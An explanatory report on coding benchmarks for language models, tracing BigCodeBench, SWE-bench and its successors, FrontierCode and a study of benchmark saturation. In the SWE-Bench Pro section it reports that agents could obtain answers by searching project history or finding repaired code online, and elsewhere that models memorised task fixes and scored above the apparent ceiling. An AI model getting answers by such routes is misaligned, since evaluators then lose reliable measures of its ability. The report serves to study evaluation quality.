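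The benchmark has 1,140 Python tasks. *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024) reports that human annotators and GPT-4 wrote them together, starting from examples in ODEX, an older benchmark. The tasks draw on 139 libraries in seven domains, including computation, visualisation and networking. Many combine several libraries, and 63% use at least one computation library, according to *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026).

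As an invented example, a task of this kind might require a function that downloads a table of sales figures, calculates the average for each month and draws the results as a bar chart. The model would need a different library for each step and would have to pass the output of each step to the next in the right form. It could interpret the request correctly and still fail because it used the wrong name for one option in the charting library.

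Each task has two versions. In BigCodeBench-Complete, the model receives a structured docstring and continues the code, as in HumanEval. In BigCodeBench-Instruct, it receives a plain-language request, closer to what a user might type into a chatbot. The benchmark's developers found that models were sensitive to wordy instructions, so a model's score depends partly on how well it handles the phrasing. Scores also varied between domains, which the developers attributed to differences in training data.

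BigCodeBench should distinguish between good models for longer than HumanEval as scores approach the ceiling, because its tasks require more knowledge and there are seven times as many of them. If two models scored near 95%, a gap of about 1.8 points would be unlikely to be due to chance, compared with 4.7 points on HumanEval.

BigCodeBench is vulnerable to contamination. Its tasks have been public since June 2024, so they could be in the training data of any model with a later cutoff, and testers cannot switch to newer tasks as they could with LiveCodeBench. Training on reworded versions of the tasks could also inflate scores, as it did on HumanEval. GPT-4 helped write the tasks, which may favour models trained on its output because they have learned from similar text.

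Researchers were still using BigCodeBench in September 2026. In October, Kadam listed HumanEval+, LiveCodeBench and two other benchmarks, but not BigCodeBench, as useful only for comparison with earlier work. The omission is weak evidence that BigCodeBench still separates the best models, because Kadam does not claim the list is complete.

In BigCodeBench, as in HumanEval, each task is to write one function from a description of what it should do. The benchmark does not test whether a model can find where to change a large program, or make the change without breaking something else.

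### SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Users of these projects report bugs and request features in messages called issues, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each pull request and kept only those that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. Because programmers had already written the issues, solutions and tests, the researchers could build a large benchmark with little manual work.

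Suppose a user reports that a project's date function crashes on 29 February. A task based on this report would work as follows:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was just before the fix.
2. It writes a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. It does not see the original programmer's solution, known as the gold patch, or the tests that came with it.
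3. The grading program applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the original fix, such as one that calls the function with 29 February.
4. It also runs tests that already passed, to check that other dates still work. The model solves the task only if all the tests pass.

The hardest part is often finding the right lines to change. The average issue is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, while the gold patch changes about 33 lines. A typical task has 51 tests that check existing behaviour, but in 60% of tasks only one test failed before the fix, so that test alone determines whether the model has solved the problem in the issue. It could accept an incomplete fix, or reject a valid one that differs from what the original programmer had in mind. SWE-bench Verified later tried to remove tasks with unfair tests.

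The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. The projects were too large for it to read in full, so a search program first selected files that shared words with the issue. With a limit of 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), this search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks.

When the researchers gave Claude 2 the files that the gold patch had changed, its score rose to 4.8%. It reached 5.9%, triple its starting score, when they also hid most of the code in those files except the lines around the original changes. Claude 2 did worse with 50,000 tokens of search results than with 13,000, so more text did not help in itself.

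Testers now usually run models inside agent software, which lets them search through files, edit code, run commands and try again after an error. The score therefore measures the model and the software together. For this reason, *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the design to 1,632 tasks in seven programming languages, tested each of nine models with three agent methods. If two developers use different agent software, the difference between their scores may have little to do with the models. HumanEval had a milder form of this problem, since changing the prompt or answer format could change a score by several points.

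Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that they could repeat their collection process to add issues newer than any model's cutoff. But the original 2,294 tasks are fixed, and their solutions were already public on GitHub. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers compared tasks from before and after the start of 2023, giving the models the files that needed editing. Claude 2 solved 4.9% of the earlier tasks and 4.2% of the later ones, and most other models did about as well on both. The researchers considered this promising, but with so few successes the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

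Newer issues would not remove the risk entirely either. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues warn that programmers often copy code between projects, so a solution with a recent date may contain code that a model saw years earlier. This is less likely with contest problems, because organisers try to set new ones.

The table compares the three designs with HumanEval.

| Benchmark | Task | Source | Grading | Defence against contamination |
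|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (2021) | Write a short Python function | 164 problems written by hand | Pass every test | Problems were new in 2021 |
| LiveCodeBench (2024) | Write a program that solves a contest problem | 1,055 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces | Pass every hidden test | Testers can select problems by date, but none are newer than April 2025 |
| BigCodeBench (2024) | Write a Python function that uses software libraries | 1,140 tasks written by annotators with GPT-4 | Pass every test | Tasks were new in 2024 |
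| SWE-bench (2023) | Change an existing project to resolve an issue | 2,294 GitHub issues from 12 Python projects | Pass tests that failed before the fix and tests that already passed | Researchers can collect newer issues, but the original set is fixed |

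## How long the SWE-bench line stayed informative, and what 60 benchmarks show

SWE-bench's tests can reject a correct fix that differs from the original programmer's. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the tasks where this was likely. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500. It released them that August as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard measure of coding ability in model launches. Anthropic reported a score of 49.0% in October 2024, and by February 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

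### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By then progress had slowed to six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They judged that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

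In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring details the description never mentioned. One example is pylint-4551, from a tool that checks Python code. A user asks for the tool's class diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmer's fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. If a model solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the tests crash before they check anything.

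In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. For example, one task from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a code change that fixed three separate issues. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI also found signs that models had memorized the tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks need an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

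OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the fixes or the exact wording of some task descriptions. Gemini recited details of one task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest examples for hints. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model had memorized, so the audit shows that contamination existed but not how much it raised scores.

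OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although its *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks have errors. OpenAI audited only some of the tasks, but by its count at least 16% of the full set have errors.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

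About 82 tasks (59.4% of 138) are flawed. If they were all unsolvable, no model could score above 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. But Claude Opus 5 leads the September 2026 leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) with 97.0%, or 485 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the flawed ones. Fifteen other models scored above 84%.

Memorization could explain the later scores, since the fixes have been on GitHub for years. But the three models that OpenAI tested had also memorized some fixes, and models with the same names score only 75% to 76% on the same leaderboard. If it does explain them, the newer models must have memorized much more.

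Stronger models may also be better at guessing what the hidden tests require. A model that follows a project's naming habits could arrive at `get_annotation` by itself, and OpenAI concedes that some models might. Such guesses are hard to distinguish from memory. GPT-5.2's knowledge of `edit_only` would help anyone working on Django, but it also revealed part of the answer.

Some of the tasks may have been more solvable than the engineers thought. OpenAI's category included tasks that were extremely difficult but not impossible. OpenAI chose the tasks because o3 had not solved them consistently, so o3 may have solved them some of the time.

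A model could also look up the answer during the test. Epoch AI deletes each project's later history and blocks internet access to prevent this. Vals AI runs its tests in isolated sandboxes but doesn't mention either precaution in its description of the method.

The results by difficulty do not show whether a model remembered the answers or is very capable. An updated version of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the tasks that should take a person less than 15 minutes and all 42 of those that should take one to four hours. GPT-5 solved 84% and 26%, respectively. A model that remembered the answers would do about equally well on easy and hard tasks, but so would a very capable model whose few failures came from bad tests. Knowing which of the flawed tasks each model solved would help, but Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its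 verdicts on individual tasks.

The benchmark no longer separates the best models. Claude Opus 5 is 1.6 points ahead of the fifth-placed model, but with 500 tasks, a gap between two scores this high has to be about 2.4 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's recommended replacement was SWE-Bench Pro, a similar benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. To reduce contamination, Scale AI took the public tasks from projects with strict "copyleft" licences, because it expected their code to be less likely to end up in training data. It also made a separate set of tasks from companies' private code. At launch the top models scored around 23%, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

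The best public score then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed problems in 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five software engineers found problems in 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

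An honest score can still exceed 70% because, although overly strict tests fail correct solutions, overly lenient ones pass incomplete solutions. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A model that solved every sound task, passed every lenient one and failed the other broken ones would score about 75% by the engineers' figures, or about 77% by the agents'. The best model scored higher than both, so it probably passed some of the overly strict tests too, as models had on SWE-bench Verified.

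Other problems also affected the scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with a plain command line and 50.7% with OpenAI's own Codex agent. CAIS also found that agents could get the answer by looking through a project's history or finding the repaired code online, and blocked both routes. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI and Anthropic had attached footnotes about memorisation to SWE-Bench Pro scores at recent launches.

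OpenAI had a commercial interest in the audit's findings. *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark in June. OpenAI published the audit on 8 July and released GPT-5.6 Sol the next day, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Fable 5 had scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.6%, and suggested that this might explain the timing.

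The timing is not evidence that the tasks are sound, and OpenAI had criticised its own benchmark in much the same way in February. But Fable 5's lead amounts to about 113 tasks, and roughly 220 tasks are broken. Without the missing verdicts, outsiders cannot tell whether broken tasks account for all of that lead, part of it or none.

### FrontierCode

OpenAI concluded that experienced developers should write new tasks specifically for testing models. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had started doing this with FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, wrote the tasks and grading criteria and spent more than 40 hours on each task.

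A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement that the maintainer would insist on before accepting the change. Otherwise, it earns points for meeting further criteria such as readable code. Some checks are ordinary tests, and a language model judges qualities that tests can't measure. A language model can also adapt the tests to the names a solution uses, which would prevent failures like the one in pylint-4551. Another check takes the tests written by the model being evaluated and runs them on the original code, where they should fail if they detect the bug.

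One FrontierCode task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of longer warnings and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of these warnings. A maintainer could reasonably insist that the function print the whole warning, but this requirement makes FrontierCode scores hard to compare with those on SWE-bench, where the same code would probably pass.

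Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the FrontierCode benchmark in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The eight listed models were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, but they span 28 points on the new version.

Cognition sells coding agents and ranks its own model, SWE-2, on the benchmark. SWE-2 came third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. But the company keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders have to rely on its own quality checks and can't audit the tasks as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. It is also hard to tell from a top score of 45.5% how long the benchmark will stay informative, since the top score on SWE-Bench Pro started at half that level.

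### How the lifespans compare

The table shows how quickly scores rose on HumanEval and the two successors to SWE-bench.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between them | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 28.8% (July 2021) | 91.0% (May 2024) | 34 months | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.0% (October 2024) | 97.0% (September 2026) | 23 months | 2.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months | 7.1 |

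SWE-Bench Pro's scores rose about four times as fast as HumanEval's, even though its tasks are far harder. SWE-Bench Pro appeared when models were improving quickly and developers already had good agent software for this kind of task, so the faster rise does not mean that it was a worse design. The agent setups also changed between the early and later scores on both SWE-bench successors, so not all of the gain comes from the models.

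The three benchmarks lost their value in different ways. HumanEval's scores approached the maximum. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified after 18 months because of its flaws, when the top score was 80.9%. The benchmark saturated later. OpenAI also withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro at a similar score. All three are still useful for weaker models. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the models that Vals AI tested score from 7.8% to 97.0%.

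### The study of 60 benchmarks

Three coding benchmarks are too few to show why some tests last longer than others. In 2022 Ott and colleagues described how scores on many AI benchmarks rise quickly and then level off, but they did not define saturation numerically or analyse its causes. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues attempted both in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They studied 60 text benchmarks, including HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. They took most of these from model developers' own reports, so the sample leans towards popular tests.

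Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are statistically indistinguishable but their scores are not near the ceiling. They measure saturation with an index:

index = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the first and fifth models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n]

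If the five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Values of at least 0.7 count as high saturation, and values of at least 0.9 as very high.

By default, n is the square root of the number of problems. The benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand problems, and Akhtar and colleagues wanted to keep the largest ones from dominating the results. HumanEval's rating depends on this choice. The first and fifth rows in OpenAI's published results are 99.3% and 95.9%, a gap of 3.4 points. HumanEval has 164 problems, so n is about 12.8, which gives a standard error of 6.0 points, an R of 0.57 and an index of 0.73, or high saturation. If n is 164 instead, the standard error is 1.7 points, R is 2.02 and the index is 0.02, or low saturation.

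Neither result is quite right. The default calculates the noise as if HumanEval had only 13 problems, which greatly exaggerates it. The formula is also unreliable for scores this close to 100%. The gap is between roughly one failed problem and seven, and an exact calculation gives about a 7% probability of a difference that large by chance. The five rows also include the same model at several effort levels, but the index counts each row as a separate model.

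With the default n, Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. When they set n to the full number of problems, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% kept the same label. A larger n always lowers the index, so this change could only reduce the count of 29. That count also includes benchmarks that have stagnated without being saturated, because the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated general benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%.

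The strongest predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of problems. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more problems mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. Designers still have good reason to include more problems, because larger tests can detect smaller differences.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Age had a more consistent effect in a model that accounted for several properties at once. But if more than two in five benchmarks saturate within two years, the short useful life of SWE-bench Verified was not unusual.

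Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from keeping test data private, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a large benefit. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would have been weak evidence that privacy helps, because at the overall saturation rate of 29 in 60 there was a 7% chance of it happening anyway.

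Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, which gives some support to FrontierCode's approach. But the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of expert authorship from the effect of age.
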